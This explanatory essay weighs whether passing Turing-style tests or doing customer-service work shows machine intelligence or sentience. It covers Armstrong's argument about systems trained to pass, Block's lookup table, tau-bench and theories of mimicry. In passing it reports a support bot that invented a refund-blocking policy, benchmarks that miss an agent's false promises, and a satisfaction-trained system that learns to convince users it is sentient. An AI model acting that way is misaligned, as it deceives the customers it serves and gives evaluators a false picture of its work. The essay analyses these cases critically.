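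ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions. The researchers showed it the description of the game that human players received and asked for a prompt that would make a language model convincing. They added only that each answer should be about as long as the person's. The model seems to have worked out what it takes to appear human, at least when given the rules of the game. Bergen had said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test, Study Finds* that models could appear human but were less able to work out what that would take.

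Thirty-six games is a small sample, though. The shares of right and wrong verdicts differed by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 33 points either way, so Finnish judges in general could be noticeably better than chance. Many of the judges wrongly took slang and missing commas as signs of a person, and when they judged by language, their wrong answers exceeded their right ones by 35 percentage points. They did better when they asked about memories, tastes and feelings. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

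The enquiry-line system, which can talk only about trains, would fail all these tests. A general model on a rail desk could probably pass as a clerk for the length of most calls. It might still give callers the wrong fare, and none of these experiments tested that kind of accuracy.

### Doing the job

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced human operators with an AI assistant built with OpenAI. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, that customers were as satisfied with it as with people, and that they came back with the same problem 25 percent less often. Customers knew they were using an AI assistant and could ask for a person instead.

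These are Klarna's own figures, and equal satisfaction doesn't mean equal skill if staff handled the harder cases. The fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence, because customers who get a wrong answer often have to come back. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach one. He said focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant alongside the human agents.

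In April 2025, Cursor, a program for writing code, was logging users out when they moved between computers. One user emailed customer support, and an AI system called Sam replied that this was expected under a new policy allowing only one device per subscription. Sam had invented the policy. The user published the reply, and other customers announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised, and the company said it would label AI replies to support emails.

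Sam passed as a member of staff, although the rule it gave was invented. The reply was convincing partly because people expect a company to have annoying rules, and a clerk has no obvious reason to make one up. Unlike the false promise of a refund on the rail line, an answer like Sam's would get poor ratings at once, so training on ratings would discourage it.

### Checking the records with tau-bench

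Tau-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues at the company Sierra introduced in 2024, tests whether an agent does the work, not how human it sounds. The agent is a language model that acts for an airline or an online shop. It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. A second language model plays the customer and has private instructions, such as to move a flight to Thursday without paying more than a certain amount. The two models talk until the customer has finished.

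A program then compares the database with the state it should be in. If the policy allowed the change, the booking must now be for Thursday, with the right fare and passengers; otherwise, it must be unchanged. The program also checks that the agent told the customer any specific information the task required. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent seems human, so an agent could say it was a machine and still get full marks.

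The benchmark also measures reliability. An agent tries each task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. The chance that *k* attempts drawn from those *n* were all successful is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all the tasks, where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *c*. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, pass^1 is 75 percent and pass^2 is 15/28, or 54 percent. The measure can separate two agents with the same average. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has a pass^8 of 90 percent. One that has a 90 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task has a pass^8 of only 43 percent (0.9⁸). On a rail line, callers with the same question would sometimes get different answers from the second agent.

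In the original tests, GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the shop tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 for the shop, which measures how often it would complete the same task in all eight attempts, was below 25 percent. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86 percent of the shop tasks and 70 percent of the airline tasks on a revised version, tau2-bench. Those are averages over single attempts, so they don't show how often the model would complete the same task eight times in a row.

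Comparing databases can miss a false answer. If a customer has no right to a refund, the database should end up unchanged. An agent that falsely says "yes, your refund is on its way" but does nothing leaves it unchanged too, so it passes unless the test also checks what the agent said. Most rail enquiries end without any change to a record, so a railway that adopted this method would have to check the answers against its timetable and fare rules.

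### What the law now requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. People must be told clearly, and no later than their first interaction. That rules out the late disclosure that softened the fall in sales in Luo's experiment. It would also rule out the railway's trial, in which callers don't know what they have reached, but the law doesn't apply to a British railway that serves only callers in Britain.

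Announcing that a caller is speaking to a program keeps her from mistaking it for a clerk, but doesn't help her judge its answers. She may still believe that her ticket is refundable because a fluent, sympathetic voice told her so. Similarly, labeling Sam's email as automated would not have made the invented policy easier for customers to check.

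## What passing proves when a system was trained to pass

When Google's engineers added "um" and "uh" to Duplex, those sounds became weaker evidence of a human speaker. In *The flawed Turing test* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, similarly argued that passing the Turing test is much weaker evidence of intelligence if the machine was designed to pass.

### The school that knew the questions

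Armstrong imagines a school inspector assessing the all-round education of a group of 14-year-olds. The pupils compare two factions of the French Revolution, quickly answer questions about prime numbers and play passable pieces from Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. The inspector is about to approve the school when he learns that the principal had predicted his questions, because he rarely changes them, and that the pupils have studied nothing but eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart operas for three years. They have learned something, but he can no longer treat these three subjects as a sample of everything they know.

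The Turing test uses conversation as a sample from which to judge whether a machine is intelligent. Armstrong imagines engineers who have never heard of the test building a machine to track rats across a city. If that machine then passed, he would conclude that it was very likely intelligent or conscious, because nobody had designed it to talk like a person. But nearly everyone has heard of the test, so he expected the first machines that passed to have been designed for it. He was willing to bet that the first would be neither conscious nor intelligent.

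Replying to a comment, Armstrong added the case of a brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular person's brain. Its builders aim to copy the brain accurately, and a badly flawed copy would be unlikely to hold a normal conversation. An emulation that passes is therefore probably a good copy, and Armstrong would accept that it is conscious, as the original person was. He would want more proof from a machine that had learned to pass by processing large amounts of data, even if it gave the same answers.

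Armstrong accepts that this is a matter of degree, and that a longer and more complicated test would give him more confidence. But Watson, the IBM program, had shocked him by winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without any of the other skills of an intelligent being. He thought engineers might similarly build "super-chatterbots", which could do nothing except chat but which a judge could identify only with long and tedious effort. If asked for a plan, a super-chatterbot would repeat other people's plans with small changes, and the result would sound good but fail. Armstrong rejects the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to people but without experiences, but he considers super-chatterbots the closest plausible thing to them.

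He doesn't separate intelligence from consciousness, and his argument is stronger for intelligence than for consciousness. A rat-tracking machine that could discuss anything would almost certainly have some general ability, but we still wouldn't know whether it felt anything.

### Putting figures on a pass

If 1 percent of a million machines are intelligent, and 90 percent of those 10,000 pass the test, then 9,000 intelligent machines pass. If only one in 10,000 of the other 990,000 passes, 99 unintelligent machines pass too. About 99 percent of the machines that pass are then intelligent.

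Now suppose that engineers train the machines for the test, and half of the unintelligent ones pass. They add 495,000 passes to the same 9,000, so only about 1.8 percent of the machines that pass are intelligent. In general,

P(intelligent | pass) = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where *p* is the share of machines that are intelligent, *a* is the share of intelligent machines that pass and *b* is the share of unintelligent ones that pass. The table keeps *p* at 1 percent and *a* at 90 percent.

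| Unintelligent machines that pass | Chance that a machine that passes is intelligent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 2 | 1.8% |

Armstrong's argument depends on *b*. Changing *a* makes little difference, because even if every intelligent machine passed, the last figure would rise only to 2 percent. The prior probability *p* matters more. If half of all machines were intelligent, a pass after training would raise the probability of intelligence to 64 percent. But whatever the prior, a pass multiplies the odds of intelligence by *a*/*b*, which is 9,000 before training and 1.8 afterwards.

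Trying many programs can also produce a pass, even if no single program is likely to succeed. If an engineer tests 10,000 unintelligent programs, each with one chance in 10,000 of passing, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one passes. An audience that sees only the winner would be wrong to treat its pass as a one-in-10,000 event.

The figure of one half is invented, and nobody knows the true value. Training for the test could also increase *p* if the easiest way to build a machine that passes were to make it intelligent.

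The enquiry-line system's training rewards good service instead of sounding human, so it falls between the rat tracker and the machine designed to pass. It is much closer to the second, because callers rate the same kind of conversation in which they later fail to recognise the program, while tracking rats doesn't involve talking to anyone.

### A judge who can ask anything

Several commenters on Armstrong's post thought the Turing test already prevents cramming. One argued that the test has no curriculum, because the judge can ask anything, and no pass mark, because a human is asked the same questions and will also struggle with any that are unreasonably hard.

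In the commenter's example, the judge asks whether his big toe or a Boeing 747 is heavier, then whether a symphony or a sonnet is heavier, and then which of those two questions is better for exposing a computer. Designers could prepare answers to a million questions like the first two, but they would need about 500 billion more to cover a follow-up about every pair. Someone replied that designers could read the judge's question online and add an answer to it, but that wouldn't prepare the machine for all the other combinations.

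This defence requires a long test. The same commenter noted that if judges had only five minutes, sceptics could say it takes six minutes to exhaust a chatbot's prepared answers. He suggested questioning the machine for half an hour, then going back to the beginning to see whether it noticed.

Another commenter objected to the comparison with Watson because a judge in a Turing test can find a weak point and keep returning to it, whereas nobody could change the later *Jeopardy!* questions to exploit mistakes in Watson's earlier answers. Armstrong agreed that Watson couldn't pass, but he was impressed that it could be so skilled with language and yet so incompetent in general. He thought engineers might eventually train a computer specifically for the Turing test too.

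These critics are in effect saying that *b* stays small however hard the builders try. That is plausible for a long test with a skilled judge who can ask about anything, but much less so for the enquiry line, where the program has been trained mainly on the questions callers ask most often. Those callers are more like the inspector who rarely changes his questions than like Turing's interrogator.

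### Tests outside the training

Armstrong's remedy is to use many different tests and keep them secret, much as machine-learning engineers test a program on examples they left out of its training. He would change the format without warning, for instance by extending the deadline, offering a bet with real money or asking for a video on some theme. He would also test machines on skills their builders hadn't aimed for, by asking a chatbot to do calculus and a calculus program to compose music.

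One commenter called this a "Turing Test of the gaps", because whenever engineers automated something, the sceptics would demand something else. Another imagined asking a mute person off the street to download voice software and persuade a judge that he wasn't a machine. Many people would fail such a test, and it would be odd to demand more from a machine than from them.

The objection is convincing if one failure counts as proof that a machine isn't intelligent, but less so if success counts as evidence that it is. Suppose half of intelligent machines could do a surprise task, but only 1 percent of unintelligent chatbots could. If a machine had already passed the Turing test after training, success at this task would raise the probability that it is intelligent from 1.8 to 48 percent, and success at a second, unrelated task would raise it to 98 percent. Failing the first task would lower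 the probability from 1.8 to 0.9 percent, a much smaller change in the odds. A task can therefore be useful even if many people would fail it.

Failing every task is more informative. If 40 percent of people can do each of ten tasks, and the abilities are unrelated, only 0.6 percent of people will fail all ten. But inabilities tend to come in groups, as with one commenter who replied that he couldn't paint, make videos, write poems or play music. The tasks therefore need to be quite different from one another.

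In a follow-up, *General intelligence test*, Armstrong conceded that he defined thinking differently from "able to pass the Turing test". He wanted a machine that wasn't extremely stupid in any area. He didn't require it to succeed at everything, because no algorithm can do well in every possible environment. Commenters doubted whether people would meet even this standard. One asked how a person would cope in a world where whatever had happened before was less likely to happen again. Another pointed out that people do badly at unfamiliar tasks as ordinary as finding a typo in a web page's code.

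The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel would agree with part of each side. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they argue that a machine's strange errors don't by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't show that it has broad abilities.

Once people discuss a surprise task online, engineers can train a system for it. Armstrong suggested disconnecting a machine from the Internet, letting human society change for a while and then asking the machine about ideas that had emerged since. Its builders couldn't prepare it for those questions, but the test would be slow.

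The enquiry-line system was designed only to answer questions about trains, so we already know it can't do calculus or compose music. Testing it on those would confirm that it is narrow, but wouldn't show how it answers questions about trains. To learn that, the railway could test it on new questions within the subject. It could stop training the system on callers' ratings, introduce a new type of ticket, give the system the written rules, and see whether it applied them correctly. A system that had learned only which phrases callers liked would do badly.

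### Chatterbots that can do other things

Language models have since passed, as Jones and Bergen found in their three-party games. The same kind of model can also correct software and complete many of tau-bench's booking tasks, where a plan that only sounded good would fail. So the systems that passed aren't the super-chatterbots Armstrong expected, whose only skill would be conversation.

His argument about evidence doesn't depend on that prediction. We know that these models have other skills because people have tested those skills separately, as he recommended. Engineers also trained the models to continue all kinds of text, including software and mathematics, and then to be useful, not only to pass the Turing test. In that respect the models are slightly like the rat tracker. But the text came from people, so learning to continue it was also good practice at sounding human.

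### The gaming problem

Signs of feeling raise a similar problem. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations with LaMDA, a language model whose replies included a statement that it was deeply afraid of being turned off. Lemoine believed LaMDA was sentient, or capable of feeling. Google called his claims "wholly unfounded" and fired him for breaking its data security rules. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the case in an essay republished by York University's news site, YFile (2023).

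They begin with animals. An animal that nurses a wound, or gives up something it values to avoid a harmful stimulus once the stimulus becomes severe enough, is probably in pain. Scientists call such behaviour a marker of pain. Evidence of this kind helped persuade people that invertebrates can suffer, and UK law now recognises octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient. Andrews and Birch argue that similar evidence doesn't work for language models. Their argument has four steps:

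1. A behaviour is evidence of sentience if sentience is the best explanation for it.
2. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, which contains plenty of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable.
3. A model can use that information to produce a believable description whether or not it feels anything.
4. So a believable description from such a model is not evidence that it feels anything.

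They call this the gaming problem, although the model needn't intend to deceive anyone. One of their examples resembles the enquiry line. A system designed to maximise user-satisfaction scores might learn that users are more satisfied when they believe it is sentient. Persuading them of this would then serve its objective, even if it had no feelings.

We also judge animals by their behaviour, without an agreed theory of what sentience is, but Andrews and Birch argue that octopuses haven't learned from human writing which behaviour people find convincing. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says nobody has to worry that a mouse knows what persuades humans and has decided to use it.

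The fourth step is slightly too strong. If 95 percent of sentient models and 90 percent of non-sentient ones would say they were afraid of being turned off, the statement would still be evidence, but it would raise the odds of sentience by only about 6 percent. It would be no evidence only if both kinds were equally likely to make it. The same applies to denials. If a company trains its model to say that it has no feelings, a sentient model might say so too.

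Physical signs have the same weakness. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors. Its face shows a pained expression when someone presses too hard. The robot only has to measure the pressure and display the matching expression, so its grimace is not evidence that it feels pain.

Andrews and Birch, like Armstrong, make an exception for brain emulation. They would take seriously the possibility that a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain feels pain if it showed the same markers of pain as the animal. Engineers who made such a copy would have reproduced the mechanism behind the animal's behaviour, instead of training a different mechanism to produce behaviour that people recognise.

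For other systems, they would examine internal features, such as the kinds of computation a system performs, rather than behaviour. They accept that theories of consciousness can't yet identify the right features, because those theories are based mainly on evidence about humans. They hope that comparing animals in which sentience evolved separately, perhaps including octopuses and insects, will reveal which features are essential.

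Researchers including Birch have also tried to adapt an animal experiment to language models, Scientific American reports. In the original work, scientists gave hermit crabs electric shocks to see how much pain would make them abandon their shells. A language model has no body to shock, and Birch said there was still no comprehensive test for sentience in AI. A model's choices are also less informative than a crab's, because its training text contains many descriptions of how people trade pain against reward.

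### The mimicry argument

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober give a more general account of why the history of a behaviour matters. They start with animal mimicry. Birds avoid the monarch butterfly because its pattern indicates poison, and they avoid the viceroy because it looks like the monarch. The viceroy has its pattern because of how birds react to the monarch's, so the pattern doesn't show that the viceroy is poisonous, although it might be.

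Every case of mimicry, on their account, involves a model, a mimic and a receiver. The model has a visible feature, S1, that normally indicates some further feature, F. The mimic has a similar visible feature, S2, and the best explanation of S2 is how receivers respond to its resemblance to S1. The receiver doesn't have to be fooled. A child's toy that says "hello" is a mimic even though its owner knows it has no intention of greeting anyone. Schwitzgebel and Pober call a system a consciousness mimic if it imitates features that would indicate consciousness in the system it was modelled on. They then argue:

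1. In mimicry, the appearance of S2 is not normally enough to infer that the mimic has F.
2. An important range of AI systems are consciousness mimics.
3. So we cannot infer that these systems are conscious from behaviour that would normally indicate consciousness in humans.

The first premise follows from the argument's definition of mimicry. If receivers' reactions fully explain the viceroy's pattern, the pattern gives us no reason to suppose that the butterfly is poisonous.

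The second is easier to dispute. Schwitzgebel and Pober support it by describing the first stage of a language model's training, which rewards only similarity to human text. The model's output depends on what people wrote, so it would be the same in a different world if the text were the same. They accept that later training complicates this, because engineers can also reward correct answers or successful actions, but they still think imitation explains most of why the models' sentences resemble ours. The argument would not apply to future models trained mainly through direct engagement with the world.

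Children also learn to talk by imitating people. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that when a child hears the word "blicket", she repeats it because she has understood that it refers to the object in front of her. Her cries and demands for food directly express what she feels and wants. We can explain a language model's request for food by its training text, without supposing that the model is hungry.

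The argument removes one reason for believing that a system is conscious, but it doesn't show that the system isn't. Mimicking an ability can even produce it. The easiest way to keep acting as if one remembers last year may be to have a long-term memory, and a demanding enough receiver might detect any simpler imitation. But most receivers are much less demanding, and someone who calls to ask for a train time is probably among the least demanding.

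Schwitzgebel and Pober think that an alien who stepped out of a spaceship and greeted us would deserve the benefit of the doubt about whether it is conscious, while a robot designed to greet people would not, even if the two behaved equally well. They don't claim that a machine's origin determines whether it is conscious. If an alien and a robot were alike in every relevant way, either both would be conscious or neither would. But we usually don't know what is relevant, and the robot may greet us only because it was designed to.

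Closer to Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* accepts that language models' sophisticated behaviour derives from our own, but asks how far we should rely on behaviour when we attribute minds to others. We rely on it with strangers every day. The mimicry argument is compatible with this, because nobody selected most of a stranger's behaviour for its effect on us. When an employer has scripted a clerk's words for their effect on customers, the same doubt applies to those words.

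### An operator who sounds sorry

Suppose a caller to the enquiry line says she has missed her train to a funeral, and the program answers, "I'm so sorry, that must be awful. The next one is at 10.40 from platform 4." Earlier callers rated similar expressions of sympathy highly, which made the program use them more often. Those callers liked the sympathy because a clerk who says such a thing usually means it.

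The program's expressions of sympathy closely fit the definition of mimicry. S1 is what a kind clerk says, F is the clerk's concern, S2 is the program's sentence, and the callers are the receivers. As in the earlier refund example, callers rate bad news higher when it comes with an apology. That would be enough to explain why training favoured the phrase, even if the program felt nothing.

The gaming problem applies here too, though the system learns from a different source. Andrews and Birch describe systems that learn what people find convincing from human writing. The enquiry-line system may have little writing to learn from, but its user ratings contain some of the same information. After enough calls, they indicate which expressions of sympathy people prefer.

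Training does reward the program for making the second sentence true, because callers who catch the train give better ratings than those who go to the wrong platform. If the train moves to platform 6, the timetable changes and so does the answer. The apology also depends on a fact, namely what the caller says. The program apologizes when a caller mentions a funeral but not when she asks about bicycles, so the apology is evidence about the caller's troubles, not about the program's feelings.

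A clerk may say the same words because his employer requires them. His apology is then weak evidence that he is sorry, for the same reason the program's is. We still believe he can feel sorry because we have plenty of other evidence that human beings have feelings, while there is no such evidence about the program.

The program might be more convincing if it said something callers disliked. If it kept saying it was tired even though each mention lowered its ratings, training for high ratings couldn't explain the remark. A fault in the program could explain it, though, and would be more likely than tiredness. In any case, training would soon make the remark rare, even if it were true.

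## Whether competence in one domain is intelligence

The enquiry-line system does its job well enough to pass for a clerk, even if it feels nothing when it apologises. Whether skill at a single job counts as intelligence depends partly on the definition. The system does well by some definitions and very badly by others.

### Behaviour and knowledge

Turing offered his game as a way to avoid definitions. Shieber quotes Daniel Dennett's complaint that philosophers treated it as a pretext for more haggling over definitions, but Shieber thinks they could hardly avoid haggling. Someone could equally propose replacing "Can machines think?" with a test of how well a machine calculates square roots, and we could reject that proposal only by comparing the test with what we already mean by thinking.

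Turing's test can't determine whether the enquiry-line system is intelligent. He thought that passing the test was enough to show intelligence, but he didn't think a machine had to pass to be intelligent. The system would fail the unrestricted test if a judge asked about *Hamlet*, but an intelligent animal such as a chimpanzee would also fail, so failing doesn't show that the system lacks intelligence.

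The approach also makes intelligence depend on the judges. Block objects in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machinelike, or accept a mindless one because they are gullible. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to Eliza in private.

The expert-system tradition gives more support to calling the enquiry line intelligent. Feigenbaum and his colleagues held that experts' competence comes mainly from knowing a great deal about their field, and much less from powerful general methods of reasoning. On this view, a program that can apply a large stock of knowledge about fares, routes and connections is intelligent about railways, and its ignorance of *Hamlet* hardly matters.

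A printed timetable contains a great deal of knowledge about trains, and nobody thinks it is intelligent. Intelligence also requires using knowledge, and expert systems often used theirs badly at the edge of their field. In 1984 the computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. If a doctor told it that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else, although the patient might die long before the course was finished. The caller who reports a boy on the track and asks for the next train exposes the same kind of gap in the enquiry-line system.

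### Performance in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, complain that Turing's test tells us almost nothing about what intelligence is. They also point out that a computer could get a respectable IQ score with a collection of special-purpose programs for common IQ questions, and be next to useless at anything else. Their own definition, universal intelligence, measures how well an agent does across all environments that a computer could simulate:

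Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which chooses the actions. An environment μ receives those actions and sends back observations and rewards, and E is the set of all computable environments. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and this total has an upper limit. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows this principle will tend to do well where simple environments are the most likely.

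A rail enquiry line is a very complicated environment because a program that simulates its callers has to produce English. Suppose the shortest such program is a million bits long, which is only 125 kilobytes. Answering every caller perfectly would then add at most 2^(−1,000,000) of the maximum reward to the system's score. In simpler environments, where the task might be to press the button that gives a reward, the trained program would mostly keep producing sentences about trains.

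The score is higher if we count the training procedure as part of the agent. A procedure that tries actions and repeats the ones that are rewarded could learn which button gives a reward, so it would get a modest score. But it would have had that score before its first call, and everything it learned about passengers would add almost nothing.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a computable measure. Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) call the definition theoretically sound but think an accurate, objective test of it is nearly impossible.

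The weights also make human skills count for very little, since human life is complicated. Legg and Hutter suggest avoiding this by measuring how long a program has to be when it can draw on background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. If the background knowledge were the railway's recorded calls, a fairly short program might simulate a caller, and skill on the enquiry line could count for much more. The system's measured intelligence therefore depends largely on which background knowledge is chosen.

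### Learning efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills over a range of tasks. He argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at one task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is little evidence of intelligence. Put very simply, an agent is more intelligent under this definition when it masters tasks that go further beyond what it has already met, and when it needs less built-in knowledge and experience to do so.

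The enquiry line does poorly by this definition. Suppose a new clerk becomes competent after 2,000 calls. The system in the earlier example needed about 4.4 million ratings, or 2,200 times as many, just to choose among replies that somebody else had written. It was also given the timetable and a way of producing sentences, so it didn't have to learn either. The skill it acquired extended little beyond the questions it had practised.

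That comparison is unfair to the system in one way. The clerk had already spent twenty years learning English and how people behave, and evolution had prepared her brain for both. Nobody knows how to measure these advantages in the same units as keypad ratings. Chollet's definition also separates agents that do equally good work. If one clerk learned the job in a week and another took five years, the quick learner is more intelligent by that definition, even if they now answer every question equally well. That seems right as a comparison of how they learn, but it is less clear that the slow learner's answers show less intelligence.

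### Block's machine

Legg and Hutter's definition places no conditions on what happens inside the agent. They acknowledge that an unintelligent machine could therefore do well under it by looking up its answers in a very large table, an objection that applies to any test of outward behaviour. Shieber traces the idea to Claude Shannon and John McCarthy in 1956, but Block's version is the best known.

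Block starts by improving the behavioural definition as much as he can. A single good conversation might be luck, and an intelligent person might be paralysed or might pretend to be stupid. He therefore considers the view that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, whether or not the agent uses that capacity. Then he describes a machine that has the capacity but, he argues, no intelligence:

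1. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour.
2. A large team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it.
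4. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and continues in the same way.

A neater version stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply for each thing the judge might say at each point. Both versions are lookup tables, because they pair every possible conversation so far with a stored reply. Block concludes that such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that behaviour alone therefore cannot make something intelligent. He calls his position psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

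He doesn't require machines to think as people do. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they talked and traded with us and we then found that their minds worked quite differently from ours. He claims only that at least one kind of processing, looking everything up, isn't intelligent.

### Whether the intelligence belongs to the makers

Block says that all the intelligence his lookup-table machine displays is its programmers'. He argues that this isn't true of every machine people design, because designers can give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, and what it does with them is its own work. A child's intelligence is likewise her own, although her parents helped to produce it. But if the lookup table makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation.

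He compares the table to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones plays each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he seems brilliant without thinking about chess. Shieber turns the trick into a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other.

In the version of the enquiry line that chooses among stored replies, whoever wrote a kind or witty reply deserves the credit for it. The callers' contribution is harder to classify, because they didn't think of any replies but their scores determined which one the program would use. If a language model produces the sentences, there may be no author to credit.

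In a footnote, Block says the table would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it instead of an author, because its processing would still be too simple. That makes the complaint about simplicity more basic than the complaint about borrowed intelligence. But he admits he can't say much about what richer processing would involve. He thinks he doesn't need to, just as we wouldn't need a better definition of life to reject one that implied paper clips were alive.

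McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes that a lookup table that passes the test must be unintelligent. He agrees that if actors or programmers wrote every reply, the judge would be talking to them after a delay. But he also imagines that cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a person's mind. In an hour, the model could go through only a finite number of states, so another program could compute its reply to every possible conversation and store the results in a table. McDermott sees this table as an "optimized" version of the model and argues that anyone who credits the model with beliefs should also credit the table with them.

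This shows that a table needn't have human authors, but not that the table thinks. A printed table of logarithms gives the same answers as the calculation that produced it, but looking up an answer involves no calculation. McDermott would reply that we should consider the whole table, not just the simple program that searches it. People who share Block's intuition will probably still say that the thinking happened earlier, when the model ran.

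Another reply, argued in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, accounts for its lack of intelligence. Block considers one possible gap in that behaviour, which is that a table written last year could contain nothing about this week's news. He answers that someone stranded on a desert island for twenty-five years would be just as ignorant without being unintelligent.

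### Whether such a machine could exist

Block's machine would be far too big to build. He supposes there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's test contains about 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly in common words, and gets about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is about 10^−35 metres).

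Block replies that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. If "intelligent" means "able to reply sensibly to anything", then an unintelligent machine with that ability would be logically impossible, even in a world with different physics. His reply works against people who define intelligence that way, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a real machine that has just passed the test might be a lookup table.

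Shieber answers that practical question by comparing the Turing test to an interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose Peter claims that two huge networks are different, rather than one network drawn in two ways. Victoria can't check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the networks, redraws it with its points scrambled, and asks Peter which one it was. He can work out the answer if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million, so twenty correct answers would leave Victoria with very little doubt, though not with a proof in the ordinary sense.

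In the same way, a judge can use a sample of conversations to test a general capacity. Say that a machine has the capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. If it succeeds in at least three-quarters of *k* conversations picked at random, the probability that it lacks the capacity and was merely lucky in the sample is less than

e^(−k/16)

or about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. (Strictly, this is the chance that a machine without the capacity would do so well.)

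A machine that had memorised only the sampled conversations would need little storage, but the judge could have picked any others, so a memorising machine needs replies for a large share of all possible conversations. That number grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber generously assumes that the universe could store 10^200 bits. English contains about five bits of information per word, so the number of possible questions exceeds that capacity after about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could store 10^1000 times as much, the number would exceed its capacity after 800 words.

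Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate. At 200 words a minute, a judge produces 16.7 bits a second, so the longest test that a memorising machine could pass is

seconds = log₂(bits of storage) / 16.7

A store the size of the universe could cover 36.6 seconds of conversation, but it would be useless because a question would take billions of years to reach the far side. If we allow for the time signals take, the limit falls to 26.9 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile that held a terabit in every cubic centimetre would cover 5.6 seconds.

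Block had speculated that infinitely divisible matter might hold the table in a space the size of a human head. Shieber replies that current physics limits how much information a region can hold even if matter is infinitely divisible. He accepts that Block is right in principle, and says his argument doesn't prove that whatever passes is intelligent. It does remove the suspicion that a machine passes by looking up whole conversations. The largest LLaMa-3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That is too small for a table of whole conversations, so the model wasn't using one when it held its own in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games.

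### The demand for compression

David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the late 1990s that a machine should have to do more than pass the Turing test. As McDermott describes their requirements, the program must also be of reasonable size, so that it has compressed its information about the world. Block's machine would be too large to meet this requirement, however well it talked.

Compression can be a sign of intelligence because a program can often save space by finding a pattern. Suppose a railway has 2,500 stations. A program that stored the next train from every station to every other, for each minute of the day, would need about 9 billion answers. A timetable of 20,000 trains with ten stops each has only 200,000 entries, and a short search procedure can work out all 9 billion answers from it. If one train's time changes, the railway has to correct only that train's entries in the timetable,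 but it might have to correct thousands of stored answers.

On the enquiry line, though, the railway compiled the timetable and may well have supplied the search procedure, so its staff deserve the credit for that compression. The system could learn other patterns from ratings, such as that callers like to hear the platform number wherever they are going.

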